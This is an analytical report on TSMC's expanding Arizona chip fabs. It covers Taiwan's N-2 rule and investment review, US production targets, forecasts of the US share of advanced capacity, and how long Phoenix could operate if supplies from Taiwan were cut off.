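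The federal government has since made permits less of an obstacle. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency told Maricopa County that TSMC could start building non-emitting parts of a fab before it had an air permit. Congress has also exempted funding decisions for some CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review, according to NIST. The later pledges come with no new grants, so they may not need such a review anyway.

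A shortage of skilled labour is the local constraint most likely to slow construction over the next few years. In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first fab because it lacked experienced tool installers, and the Congressional Research Service lists a lack of skilled workers among the reasons for delays at US chip plants. TSMC is now equipping its second fab and is about to start moving tools into the third, while crews build two more fabs and a packaging plant. Yet it puts its construction workforce at about 12,000, the same as in 2023. It also competes with data centre builders for electricians and pipefitters.

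Some evidence goes against this view. The first fab met its original deadline after all, and the second is ahead of its 2024 schedule. Danny Seiden, head of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce and Industry, told Axios that foreign investors used to ask about talent but now ask first about energy, then water. Seiden's job is to promote the state, and many of those investors may not be building fabs. Still, a labour shortage would probably delay a fab only by months, since TSMC can pay more, bring in specialists and move crews between buildings.

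Electricity is likely to become a tighter limit than labor in the 2030s, when most of the later fabs would open, because power plants and transmission lines can take longer to build than a fab. Water is the least likely of the three to delay construction, if the reclamation plant opens on time and TSMC enlarges it as promised.

Darko (2026) reports in *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory* that TSMC is considering a site in that part of Texas, and residents already want to know how a fab would affect their groundwater. A Texas plant could give TSMC access to another workforce and power grid, though the company has not said that limits in Phoenix are the reason for its interest.

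## Taiwan's control over the technology

TSMC also needs permission from Taiwan's government to expand in Phoenix. By statute, the government can refuse to let the company send capital abroad. It also limits how new the technology in foreign fabs may be, under a policy that officials call the N-2 rule, which has changed several times since 2024.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of Taiwan's Statute for Industrial Innovation requires companies to get approval before making large investments abroad. The threshold has been NT$1.5 billion (about $47 million), so every large capital injection into TSMC Arizona needs approval. The Department of Investment Review in the Ministry of Economic Affairs handles the applications. A review committee approved the latest one, for $20 billion, less than two months after TSMC's board voted for it, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026).

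In April 2025 Taiwan's legislature strengthened Article 22. Until then, the grounds for refusing an investment were in the ministry's own regulations, and a company that ignored them faced no fine. The amendment wrote the grounds into the statute, including harm to national security or Taiwan's economic development and breaches of international agreements. The ministry can also attach conditions to an approval or cancel it later. Officials expected the new provisions to take effect around the end of 2025, after the ministry wrote detailed rules.

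The ministry can fine a company up to NT$1 million for investing without approval, and up to NT$10 million, repeatedly, for ignoring an order to correct a violation. These fines are small for TSMC, which earned NT$10 million in less than two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But TSMC would have other reasons to obey, since it relies on the government for land, water and electricity, and the state's National Development Fund owns about 6% of its shares and has a seat on its board.

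| Control | Status | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of foreign investment | Law | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Capital that companies send abroad |
| List of core technologies | Law, under the National Security Act | National Science and Technology Council draws up the list; courts punish offenders | Theft or unauthorised transfer of trade secrets, including processes at 14 nm and below |
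| N-2 rule | Policy | The cabinet and its ministries | How new the technology in foreign fabs may be |
| "Three priorities" | Policy | The cabinet and the economics ministry | General aims for capacity, technology and suppliers |

The list of core technologies is mainly a defence against spies and disloyal employees. It doesn't stop TSMC from using its own processes in its foreign fabs.

### Whether Taiwan has approved the July expansion

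On 22 July, Lu Yu-ling, a legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, asked Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin whether TSMC had applied to invest the new $100 billion and whether the ministry had reviewed it, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證*.

The ministry does not seem to have approved any of the expansion. As of late September, its latest approval was for $20 billion on 2 July, which predates the expansion. The department said it had seen no fixed pattern in the timing or size of TSMC's requests, Newtalk reports. It will therefore probably review the expansion in instalments over many years, when TSMC needs the money, and may never vote on the whole $265 billion plan.

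Reviewing the plan in instalments lets Taiwan's government adjust its decisions as technology and politics change. But it weakens the government's position, because TSMC will make each request after promising the plants to customers and the US government, and perhaps after starting to build them. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in December without having to show that Taiwan had approved all the capital for it.

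TSMC can do some of the work without new approvals, using capital that Taiwan has already approved and the Arizona subsidiary's profits and subsidies. But this money would not pay for many fabs at $20 billion or more each. If Taiwan refused to approve more capital, TSMC would probably have to slow the project or borrow heavily in the United States.

### How the N-2 rule developed

In "N-2", N is the newest generation of chip technology in Taiwan. A fab abroad may use a generation numbered g only if

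N − g ≥ 2.

If the newest generation in Taiwan is number 10, for example, TSMC can use number 8 abroad but not number 9. The statute doesn't contain this two-generation rule, but officials can apply it through the investment review by refusing to approve investment in a fab that would break it or by attaching a condition on technology.

Taiwan's policy has both loosened and tightened. In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, told legislators that Taiwan's rules meant TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips abroad. Two months later he said those rules belonged to the past and private companies should make their own decisions. In April 2025, when the legislature amended Article 22, Premier Cho Jung-tai described an N-1 rule, under which foreign fabs had to be one generation behind those in Taiwan. Late that year Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology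 Council, said the limit was now N-2, or two generations.

A later government could relax the rule without a vote in the legislature, and the current one could make an exception, for example in return for lower US tariffs. But either government would have to defend the decision in public, and since 2025 the law has given the government clear grounds to refuse.

### When Arizona could make A14 chips

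TSMC plans to make A14 chips in Phoenix but has given no date. Under the N-2 rule, the earliest permitted date depends on when newer nodes enter volume production in Taiwan.

| Node | Start of volume production in Taiwan | Change from earlier nodes |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Late 2022 | Last generation of FinFETs |
| N2 | Late 2025 | First nanosheet transistors |
| A16 | Second half of 2026, according to TSMC's original plan | N2's transistors, with power lines on the back |
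| A14 | 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets |
| A13 | 2029 | A slightly smaller version of A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14's technology, with power lines on the back |
| Next full node | No firm date; probably 2030 or 2031 | Not announced in detail |

The date in the last row is an estimate. N2 came three years after N3, and A14 should come about three years after N2, so the next full node would start around 2031. In 2023, TSMC showed a long-range roadmap with a node called A10 around 2030.

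The rule would allow TSMC to make A14 chips abroad once Taiwan has a node two generations newer. TSMC sells many variants of each node, and the government has not published a list of which ones count as new generations. Three ways of counting give very different answers about when A14 could be made abroad.

| What counts as a generation | The two generations after A14 | Earliest A14 production abroad |
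|---|---|---|
| Every process with its own name | A13 and A12 | 2029 |
| New transistors, or power lines moved to the back | A12, then the next full node | About 2031 |
| Full nodes only | The next full node, then the one after it | About 2034 |

TSMC's existing plans help to choose between these. When the second Arizona fab starts making N3 chips in 2027, TSMC will be making N2 and probably A16 chips in Taiwan. N3 will be two generations behind if A16 counts as a separate generation from N2, but only one if it doesn't. Likewise, if the third fab starts making N2 chips around the end of 2028, it will be two generations behind A14 only if A16 counts.

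If only full nodes counted, both fabs would therefore break the rule, unless the government exempted plans that predate it. It seems more likely that officials count A16 as a generation. A12 changes A14 in the same way that A16 changes N2, so it should count too. A13 is a smaller change and probably shouldn't. On this basis, the best estimate for A14 in Arizona is about 2031.

That is close to when the fifth fab could be ready anyway, between mid-2030 and late 2031. The N-2 rule might therefore delay A14 there by up to a year, or not at all. If officials counted only full nodes, the delay would be roughly three years, and TSMC would probably open the fab with N2 or A16 and convert it later.

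In an example reported in 2025, Lin said that if TSMC had developed 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre technology in Taiwan, it could take 1.6-nanometre technology abroad. "Developed" could mean that a process works in the laboratory or in trial runs, which would make the date earlier. TSMC plans about a year between A14's first customer runs and volume production. If the next full node has a similar gap, counting from its first runs would allow A14 in Arizona around 2030.

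Officials could also apply the test when TSMC asks to send capital abroad, rather than when the fab opens. TSMC might then have to wait until 2031 to send money for A14 machines, and production would start even later. But a fab's shell is not tied to one node, so TSMC can build it first and tell the ministry later which process it wants to install.

### How much production the United States wants

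US officials have named targets for moving chip production, but they have measured them in different ways.

| Date | Official | Target |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | The United States makes about half the chips it needs, and Taiwan makes the other half |
| January 2026 | Howard Lutnick | 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production moves to the United States |
| July 2026 | Donald Trump | 40–60% of chip manufacturing is in the United States before he leaves office |
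| October 2026 | Donald Trump | The United States has half of the world's chip capacity |

The two July and October statements come from 中央社's *川普再提台灣 稱卸任前40%至60%晶片製造落腳美國* (2026) and 三立新聞網's *連2天提台灣！川普點名「台積電砸2650億美元」*.

These targets differ enormously in size. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, so making half of those at home would take

25% × 50% = 12.5%

of world production. Trump's October target is four times as large and would make the country a huge exporter of chips. Lutnick's January target is different again, because it concerns Taiwan's industry alone and includes suppliers.

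Trump's deadline is unrealistic for world production. He leaves office in January 2029, and fabs that companies have not yet started building will produce no chips by then. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that the US share of world fab capacity would grow from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032. Companies have announced many more US plants since, but the forecast would have to be far too low for Trump to reach even 40%.

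Taiwanese officials have rejected the targets. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in 2025 that her negotiators had not agreed to an equal split, and in February 2026 that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity was impossible. In January 2026, Kung estimated that Taiwan would still have 85% of the two countries' combined capacity for 5-nanometre and newer chips in 2030, and 80% in 2036. The July pledge came after that estimate and could lower those shares.

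In early July, Trump predicted that the US share of the chip market would reach 50%. Kung replied that TSMC had announced 16 wafer and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could never match that number, according to 中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Two weeks later, TSMC raised its Arizona plan from eight plants to 12, narrowing the gap.

Kung's argument still holds if it includes Taiwan's existing plants. The ministry said in September that TSMC had 19 advanced wafer and packaging plants running there. Kung's 16 would bring that to 35, so Arizona's 12 would be about a quarter of the total for Taiwan and Arizona. Plants differ in size, and TSMC could add more in either country, but this count does not support a 50% share.

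### Taiwan's response to Trump's figures

Two months before the Phoenix ceremony, Taiwan's government had responded to a figure even higher than $365 billion. On 1 October, Trump told *Time* magazine that "a great Taiwanese chip company" was investing $500 billion in the United States. The economics ministry avoided saying that Trump was wrong. It replied the next day that TSMC's public total was $265 billion and that people should rely on the company's own statements, Newtalk reported.

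In December the government seems to have left the correction to TSMC. Taiwan's media were divided. 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* reported $365 billion as TSMC's cumulative investment. 愛傳媒 wrote that Trump's remark had forced TSMC to clarify, and treated the scene on stage as a joke that had got out of hand.

The government has a practical reason to follow TSMC's figure. If it accepted $365 billion, opposition legislators could ask who had approved the extra $100 billion, and US negotiators could treat it as a promise. Openly contradicting Trump would also be risky while Taiwan was still negotiating tariffs.

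### The debate over "hollowing out"

On the day Wei announced the July expansion, Taiwan's cabinet promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*). It also said it respected companies that expanded in the United States to meet global demand, and it backed more fabs in Taiwan (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*).

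Under the economics ministry's "three priorities", the largest manufacturing capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete network of suppliers would all stay in Taiwan, according to 中央社's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026). These priorities are relative, and the ministry has not set a minimum share of capacity, so Taiwan's share could fall from 90% to 51% and still be the largest.

Opposition politicians say the government is letting the United States hollow out Taiwan's most important industry. Former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the KMT, went further after the March 2025 pledge, accusing the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Critics also joke that TSMC is turning into 美積電, roughly "American Semiconductor". They worry that engineers and suppliers may follow the fabs to Phoenix, and that TSMC, with limited money and staff, can't use the same people in two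 places.

The 13 plants that TSMC is building in Taiwan are the best evidence against the claim that the island's chip industry is being hollowed out, since a departing industry would not build on that scale. People in the industry told 三立新聞網, in *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫*, that TSMC was expanding on two tracks, with research and the newest nodes in Taiwan. They said the Kaohsiung site had gone from announcement to volume production in two years. They were probably counting from TSMC's 2023 decision to make 2-nanometre chips there, since construction had started in 2022, but Kaohsiung was still faster than Phoenix.

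Taiwan might also struggle to host all the plants TSMC needs. At the hearing where Lu questioned Kung, the independent legislator Chen Chao-ming attacked a government plan to make large electricity users install their own generators and storage, saying it amounted to preparing for war. The plan also suggests that officials are worried about supplying big factories from the public grid, and TSMC is the largest of these users. Some of the Arizona plants may therefore add capacity that Taiwan could not easily have hosted.

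The critics have a stronger case when they ask for proof. The government's assurance rests on a rule it can change without a vote, a definition of a chip generation it hasn't published, and priorities with no numerical targets. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing how it counts generations and setting a minimum share of advanced capacity for Taiwan. Doing so would also make it harder to compromise with Washington, which may be why the government hasn't done it.

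### The silicon shield

The fear of losing TSMC is partly about security. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out using force. According to the "silicon shield" argument, the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips helps to protect the island, both by deterring China from attacking and by giving the United States and others a reason to help if China attacks anyway. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

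Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion and reduce China's output by almost 17% in the first year. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable, because they need constant supplies and support from Europe, Japan and the United States.

But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and governments sometimes go to war despite enormous economic costs, as Russia did in Ukraine. US export controls also keep TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less from a halt in production at the newest nodes than if it could buy freely. Fabs in Arizona would change Beijing's calculation very little, since most of the damage to China would come from lost trade, sanctions and the fighting itself.

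The second claim is more relevant to Phoenix. If American companies can get enough advanced chips at home, a US president would have one less reason to risk a war with China. This is the most serious objection to the expansion, and it applies even if TSMC keeps its newest technology in Taiwan, because a large supply of chips two generations old would keep most data centres, phones and weapons programmes going.

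Lutnick, by contrast, argued in September 2025 that an equal split of chip production would make Taiwan safer, because if Taiwan made 95% of the chips, the United States would struggle to get those it needed to defend the island. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is reasonable. A country that loses most of its supply of advanced chips in the first week of a blockade may look for a quick settlement with China instead of fighting. US support for Taiwan also has causes other than chips. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island, in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed.

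Neither version can be tested without a crisis. Chips probably add to Taiwan's importance in Washington without being the main reason for US support, and the Arizona plants will probably reduce this effect gradually over the 2030s. Taiwan would be in most danger if American politicians came to believe they could do without its fabs while the US still depended on them.

The N-2 rule does little about this risk because it restricts how advanced TSMC's overseas technology can be, not how much TSMC can produce abroad. The rule would allow TSMC to build 20 fabs in Arizona as long as each used a node two generations old. To protect the silicon shield, Taiwan would also need to limit how much capacity TSMC builds abroad. Article 22 probably allows that, since the ministry can refuse an investment that would harm national security or the economy. But using it to block investment in Arizona would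 put the trade deal at risk.

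## How far Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan

About a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers now come from Phoenix. Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, told *The New York Times* that the site makes about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometres, while TSMC makes 250,000–300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, according to 三立新聞網. Jones put Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10–12%, but he seems to have divided Arizona's output by Taiwan's. Arizona's share of their combined output is 9–11%.

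TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's output. Jones's estimate is 50% above the 20,000 wafers a month that the company planned in 2020, but it is still plausible because Apple alone may take up to 14,000.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of world production vary more. Insurance Journal (2026) says Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data rather than store it. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts its share of advanced capacity at over 90%. The two sources probably define "advanced" differently. Intel and Samsung make many chips at nodes a little behind TSMC's newest, so a looser definition lowers Taiwan's share.

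### Forecasts for about 2030

The same problem affects forecasts of the US share, which range from 6% to about 30%. Taiwan's economics ministry gives one of the lower estimates, 15% in 2030 and 20% in 2036, and compares the United States only with Taiwan. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said TSMC's planned 3-nanometre fab in Japan would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage points, TrendForce reports.

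Lien Hsien-ming, head of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to be in the United States when Trump's term ends, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). He was responding to Lutnick's target of 40%.

Two of the higher forecasts include chipmakers other than TSMC. TrendForce expects the United States to have 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group forecast the same share for 2032. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) defines advanced logic as anything below 10 nanometres. By that definition, the US share was 0% in 2022, according to Converge Digest's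 *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*.

TrendForce estimated in March 2025 that US fabs would have only 6% of TSMC's capacity in 2035 (SemiMedia, *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030*, 2025). That figure covers every process node, including older ones, whose chips TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan.

| Forecast | What it counts | US share | Date |
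|---|---|---|---|
| Lien | TSMC's advanced production | Under 15% | January 2029 |
| Taiwan's economics ministry | Capacity below 5 nm in Taiwan and the US | 15%, then 20% | 2030, then 2036 |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | World capacity at "advanced" nodes | 28% | 2030 |
| SIA and Boston Consulting Group | World logic capacity below 10 nm | 28% | 2032 |
| TSMC, 2025 | Its own capacity at 2 nm and newer | About 30% | When six Arizona fabs are complete |
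| TrendForce, March 2025 | All of TSMC's capacity | 6% | 2035 |

All six forecasts predate the July 2026 pledge. The ministry's figures are more useful than the 28% for Nvidia and Apple, because the two companies can't quickly move a design from TSMC to Intel or Samsung. Wei said on the July call that it takes about five years to test a process, prepare capacity and increase output, according to TSMC's transcript. He has an interest in making switching sound difficult, but customers do have to redo much of a chip's physical design when they change foundries.

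Hitendra Chaturvedi, a supply chain professor at Arizona State University, said in June that TSMC's Arizona fabs would make about 100,000 wafers a month if everything went to plan (Morrow, 2026, *Arizona chip production lags behind global output as US trade deficit climbs*). That would be more than three times Jones's figure for current output. Chaturvedi spoke before TSMC enlarged the plan, and Morrow doesn't give the year the fabs would reach that output.

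SEMI, a chip-industry association, expects the world's advanced chipmaking capacity to grow by 69% from 2024 to 2028, or about 14% a year. At that rate, Phoenix would need to go from 30,000 wafers a month now to 39,000 in 2028 just to keep its share. The second fab should raise capacity well above that.

### TSMC's 30% figure

In 2025, TSMC forecast that its Arizona site would make about 30% of its most advanced chips "after completion", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. At the time, completion meant all six fabs. TSMC has not started the sixth, so the forecast is for the 2030s.

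When Wei announced the additional $100 billion in July 2026, he didn't give a new percentage. A rough calculation shows how far it could move. Four of the original six fabs were for N2 or newer nodes. If those four are 30% of TSMC's capacity at these nodes, the rest of the company has the equivalent of

4 ÷ 0.3 − 4 ≈ 9.3 fabs.

The July pledge probably adds about three more wafer fabs in Phoenix, for a total of seven. If TSMC changed nothing elsewhere, Arizona's share would rise to

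7 ÷ (7 + 9.3) ≈ 43%.

But TSMC is expanding in Taiwan too. If it added seven fabs there beyond its 2025 plans, Arizona's share would stay at 30%. Some of the 13 plants it is building in Taiwan were already in those plans, and some are for packaging, so Arizona's eventual share is probably between 30% and 40%.

Arizona does not yet make chips at these nodes. At a technology symposium earlier in 2026, TSMC projected that its 2-nanometre capacity would grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling. Wei said in July that the growth would be even faster. Almost all of this capacity will be in Taiwan, because the third Phoenix fab is unlikely to open before the end of 2028. American companies will therefore probably depend more on Taiwan for the newest chips over the next two years, even as Arizona's total output grows.

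### What Arizona could make if Taiwan were cut off

Suppose a blockade or a war stopped all shipments from Taiwan while the Phoenix site kept running. The number of AI processors it could make dies for each month is

P = W × d × Y ÷ k,

where W is the number of wafers a month, d is the number of dies on each wafer, Y is the yield and k is the number of dies in each processor. With 10,000 wafers, 60 dies per wafer, a yield of 70% and two dies per processor, the result is

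10,000 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 210,000 processors a month.

The figure of 10,000 wafers is an assumption about how much of the fab would be used for AI chips. Jones's estimate for the whole fab is 30,000, so even if Apple kept 14,000 wafers, 16,000 would be left. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's largest dies at close to 800 square millimetres, which gives about 65 per wafer.

The yield is the least certain number. Patel and colleagues note that most of Arizona's early production was AMD and Apple dies of around 100 square millimetres, so the good yields reported then are weak evidence about dies eight times as large. At the 0.1 defects per square centimetre in the earlier example, 45% of the large dies would have no defects. Nvidia also sells dies with some faulty parts switched off, so 70% usable dies is a reasonable guess.

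Nvidia's figures allow a rough comparison with current shipments. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that it had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He expected total shipments of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, to reach 20 million by the end of 2026. He seems to have counted each die as a GPU. If so, Nvidia planned to ship another seven million two-die processors in about 15 months, or roughly 470,000 a month.

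| Case | Wafers a month | Dies per wafer | Yield | Processors a month | Share of Nvidia's planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10,000 | 60 | 70% | 210,000 | 45% |
| Same wafers, only perfect dies | 10,000 | 65 | 45% | 146,000 | 31% |
| Whole fab except Apple's wafers | 16,000 | 65 | 70% | 364,000 | 77% |
| Whole fab, only perfect dies | 30,000 | 65 | 45% | 439,000 | 93% |
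| Whole fab | 30,000 | 65 | 70% | 683,000 | 145% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Nvidia's plan is more than a year old and leaves out the processors that AMD, Google and others design, and Wei said in July that demand for AI chips was growing faster than TSMC had forecast in January. Even so, a single fab that made only AI processors could supply dies for a large part of Nvidia's sales, because these processors are expensive but use relatively few wafers.

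Finishing the processors would be much harder. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) pointed out in July that TSMC still packages the Blackwell dies from Phoenix in Taiwan. If the cut-off came tomorrow, the United States would have hundreds of thousands of dies a month but almost no finished processors. TSMC plans to open its first Arizona packaging plant before 2029. The figures in the table become realistic only after it opens, and only if memory still arrives from South Korea.

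By then Nvidia will want newer nodes for its best processors. The second fab could help by making N3 chips. If it made 25,000 wafers a month, all for AI, it would add another 569,000 processors a month at the same die size and yield. If each processor had four dies instead of two, the number would fall to about 284,000.

An AI server also needs other chips. Wei said in July that AI data centres were using more general-purpose processors, nearly all of them from TSMC's customers. He also said that power-management chips, which use technology as old as 180 nanometres, were in short supply. TSMC's Phoenix plants don't use such old technology, and two other Taiwanese companies, UMC and PSMC, are among the main producers of these chips. Losing that supply could leave American companies with AI processors they couldn't install.

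### What the fabs would still need from Taiwan

Phoenix has TSMC fabs but very little of what surrounds the company's fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues report that Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in 2025 that the company's success in Taiwan came from a "one-hour semiconductor ecosystem", in which it can get anything it needs within an hour. They add that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan.

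Specialised chemicals would probably be the first problem. Citing SIA data, Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not yet set up plants in Arizona. The site therefore relied on suppliers in Asia. Many of these chemicals, including most of the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, come from Japan, so losing Taiwan would not stop every delivery. But a fab can't skip a step when one acid or solvent is missing, and a substitute with slightly different impurities can ruin wafers.

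Gases are less of a worry, because the industrial gas company Linde supplies them from near the fab. But TSMC depends on Linde in Phoenix for systems it runs itself in Taiwan, and a Linde outage in 2025 ruined thousands of wafers.

Losing the supply of masks from Taiwan would affect new products more than existing ones. Phoenix already has masks for the chips it makes and can keep using them, but they need cleaning and repair, and TSMC makes most of its advanced masks in Taiwan. Intel's mask shop in the United States could make some replacements, but it would need TSMC's design data and months of tests. Until then, Phoenix could keep making Blackwell dies but might not be able to start making a new design.

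Spare parts could be less of a problem than they seem, because the toolmakers are mostly American, Dutch and Japanese. They keep service staff and stocks of parts in Taiwan because TSMC's fabs are there. If those fabs stopped running, Phoenix would have a better claim on new parts from ASML and Applied Materials. But some components come from Taiwanese subcontractors, and one missing part can stop a tool.

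The engineers would be harder to replace. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from about 2022, the engineering and policy researcher Hassan Khan recalled TSMC's leadership saying that its best engineers take two days to get to Arizona and arrive jet-lagged. If Taiwan were cut off, they might not be able to come. The Taiwanese engineers already in Phoenix could keep the N4 line running, but they couldn't consult colleagues in Taiwan about unfamiliar faults, and some would want to return to their families.

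Losing TSMC's research in Taiwan would take the longest to have an effect, but it might be the largest loss. TSMC develops its new nodes in Taiwan, and the research centre it has promised in Phoenix would not replace the laboratories in Hsinchu. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and increase production. Without Taiwan, the Phoenix plants could keep making chips on the nodes already in production there, but Intel and Samsung would move ahead.

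### How long Phoenix could run alone

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long the Arizona fabs could run without Taiwan. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the SIA, came closest in the ChinaTalk interview. He said that a country rebuilding Taiwan's capacity without its engineers would be "a decade behind, at least". But he was discussing building new fabs after losing Taiwan's, and he spoke before Phoenix had a working fab, which it has now had for two years.

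In principle, the fab would stop when the first essential input ran out. If S is the stock of an input and u is the amount the fab uses each day, then the time until it stops is

T = the smallest value of S ÷ u.

A fab with two years of spare parts but only 30 days' supply of an irreplaceable acid can run for only 30 days. TSMC has not published how much of each supply it keeps, so any estimate of how long the Phoenix fab could run is a guess. If Japan, South Korea and Europe could still ship their chemicals and parts, the fab could perhaps run at reduced output for a year or more while suppliers replaced what had come from Taiwan. If a war also closed the sea and air routes around Japan and South Korea, the fab might run for only weeks or a few months.

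TSMC and the US government could lengthen that time by storing critical chemicals, masks and parts in Arizona. Some chemicals spoil within months, so a large stock would need constant replacement, but it would still cost very little compared with a new fab.

If supplies from Taiwan were cut off, American manufacturers would be affected long before the Phoenix plants ran out of supplies. During the last chip shortage, manufacturers held only about five days' worth of chips, according to ChinaTalk.

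### How analysts judge the gain in security

Jones called the Arizona site a major achievement but said it didn't greatly change the situation. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly expects Taiwan to make most advanced chips for the foreseeable future because of its cluster of suppliers and skilled workforce. Still, it doesn't consider the effort to bring chipmaking to the United States misguided.

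According to the Central News Agency, *The New York Times* reported in June 2026 that the United States had become more dependent on Taiwan because TSMC did almost all of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

The conservative Heritage Foundation is more positive. In *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (May 2026), it calls the expansion "strategic insurance" that will make the economy more resilient. It also warns that the Arizona plants won't remove every foreign risk immediately, won't be very profitable at first, and could suffer if the AI boom ends.

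Patel and colleagues make a better argument for the fabs. They estimate that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades, and contrast this with the 2021 shortage, which lasted months and involved mostly older chips. That shortage still cost the United States about 1% of GDP, or $240 billion, according to the director of the National Economic Council. A crisis in the Taiwan Strait could cause much larger losses. Industries that use chips directly in their products account for 5.3% of the world's output, or almost $6 trillion a year, Insurance Journal reports.

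These analysts disagree more about the purpose of the fabs than about the facts. If the aim is to keep the American economy supplied with phones, computers and servers, the Arizona fabs will not be enough until the mid-2030s at the earliest. Even under the Taiwanese ministry's forecast for 2036, losing Taiwan would remove 80% of the two countries' combined newest capacity.

Phoenix is already quite valuable for protecting the most important uses of chips and as a base for rebuilding. Weapons, telecom networks and hospitals need far fewer advanced chips than consumers do, and many can use N4 or older technology. Breckenfeld argued that a workforce is harder to replace than a factory, which makes the engineers and technicians in Phoenix as valuable as the machines. But the benefit for AI processors will be limited until about 2029, when TSMC should be able to package them in Phoenix.

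### More AI chips, and who controls them

The Arizona plants also matter even if chip supply from Taiwan is never disrupted, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing as the constraint on building more AI computing power. It quotes a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity.

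Phoenix adds capacity, but not yet for the chips whose shortage seems worst. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said investors assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30–50% higher than TSMC could supply. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number. The first Phoenix fab makes only N4, so it does little to close this gap directly. The second should help from late 2027 if TSMC can also package the extra AI dies.

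The US government wants influence over where advanced chips are made as well as how many are made. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that TSMC and White House officials had discussed a possible fab in the United Arab Emirates. According to Patel and colleagues, the talks reportedly collapsed because the US government wanted sovereign control over the site and the Emirates refused. In June 2025, Wei said TSMC had no plans for a fab in the Middle East. The US government doesn't face that problem in Phoenix, where US law already applies.

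TSMC still develops its chip technology in Taiwan, so having fabs in the United States doesn't give the country control over the technology they use. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that cooperation on AI chips is tying US interests more closely to Taiwan's. Each fab TSMC adds in Phoenix will make the United States less dependent on factories in Taiwan, but it won't reduce dependence on TSMC as long as its plants there rely on new processes and experienced engineers from Taiwan.
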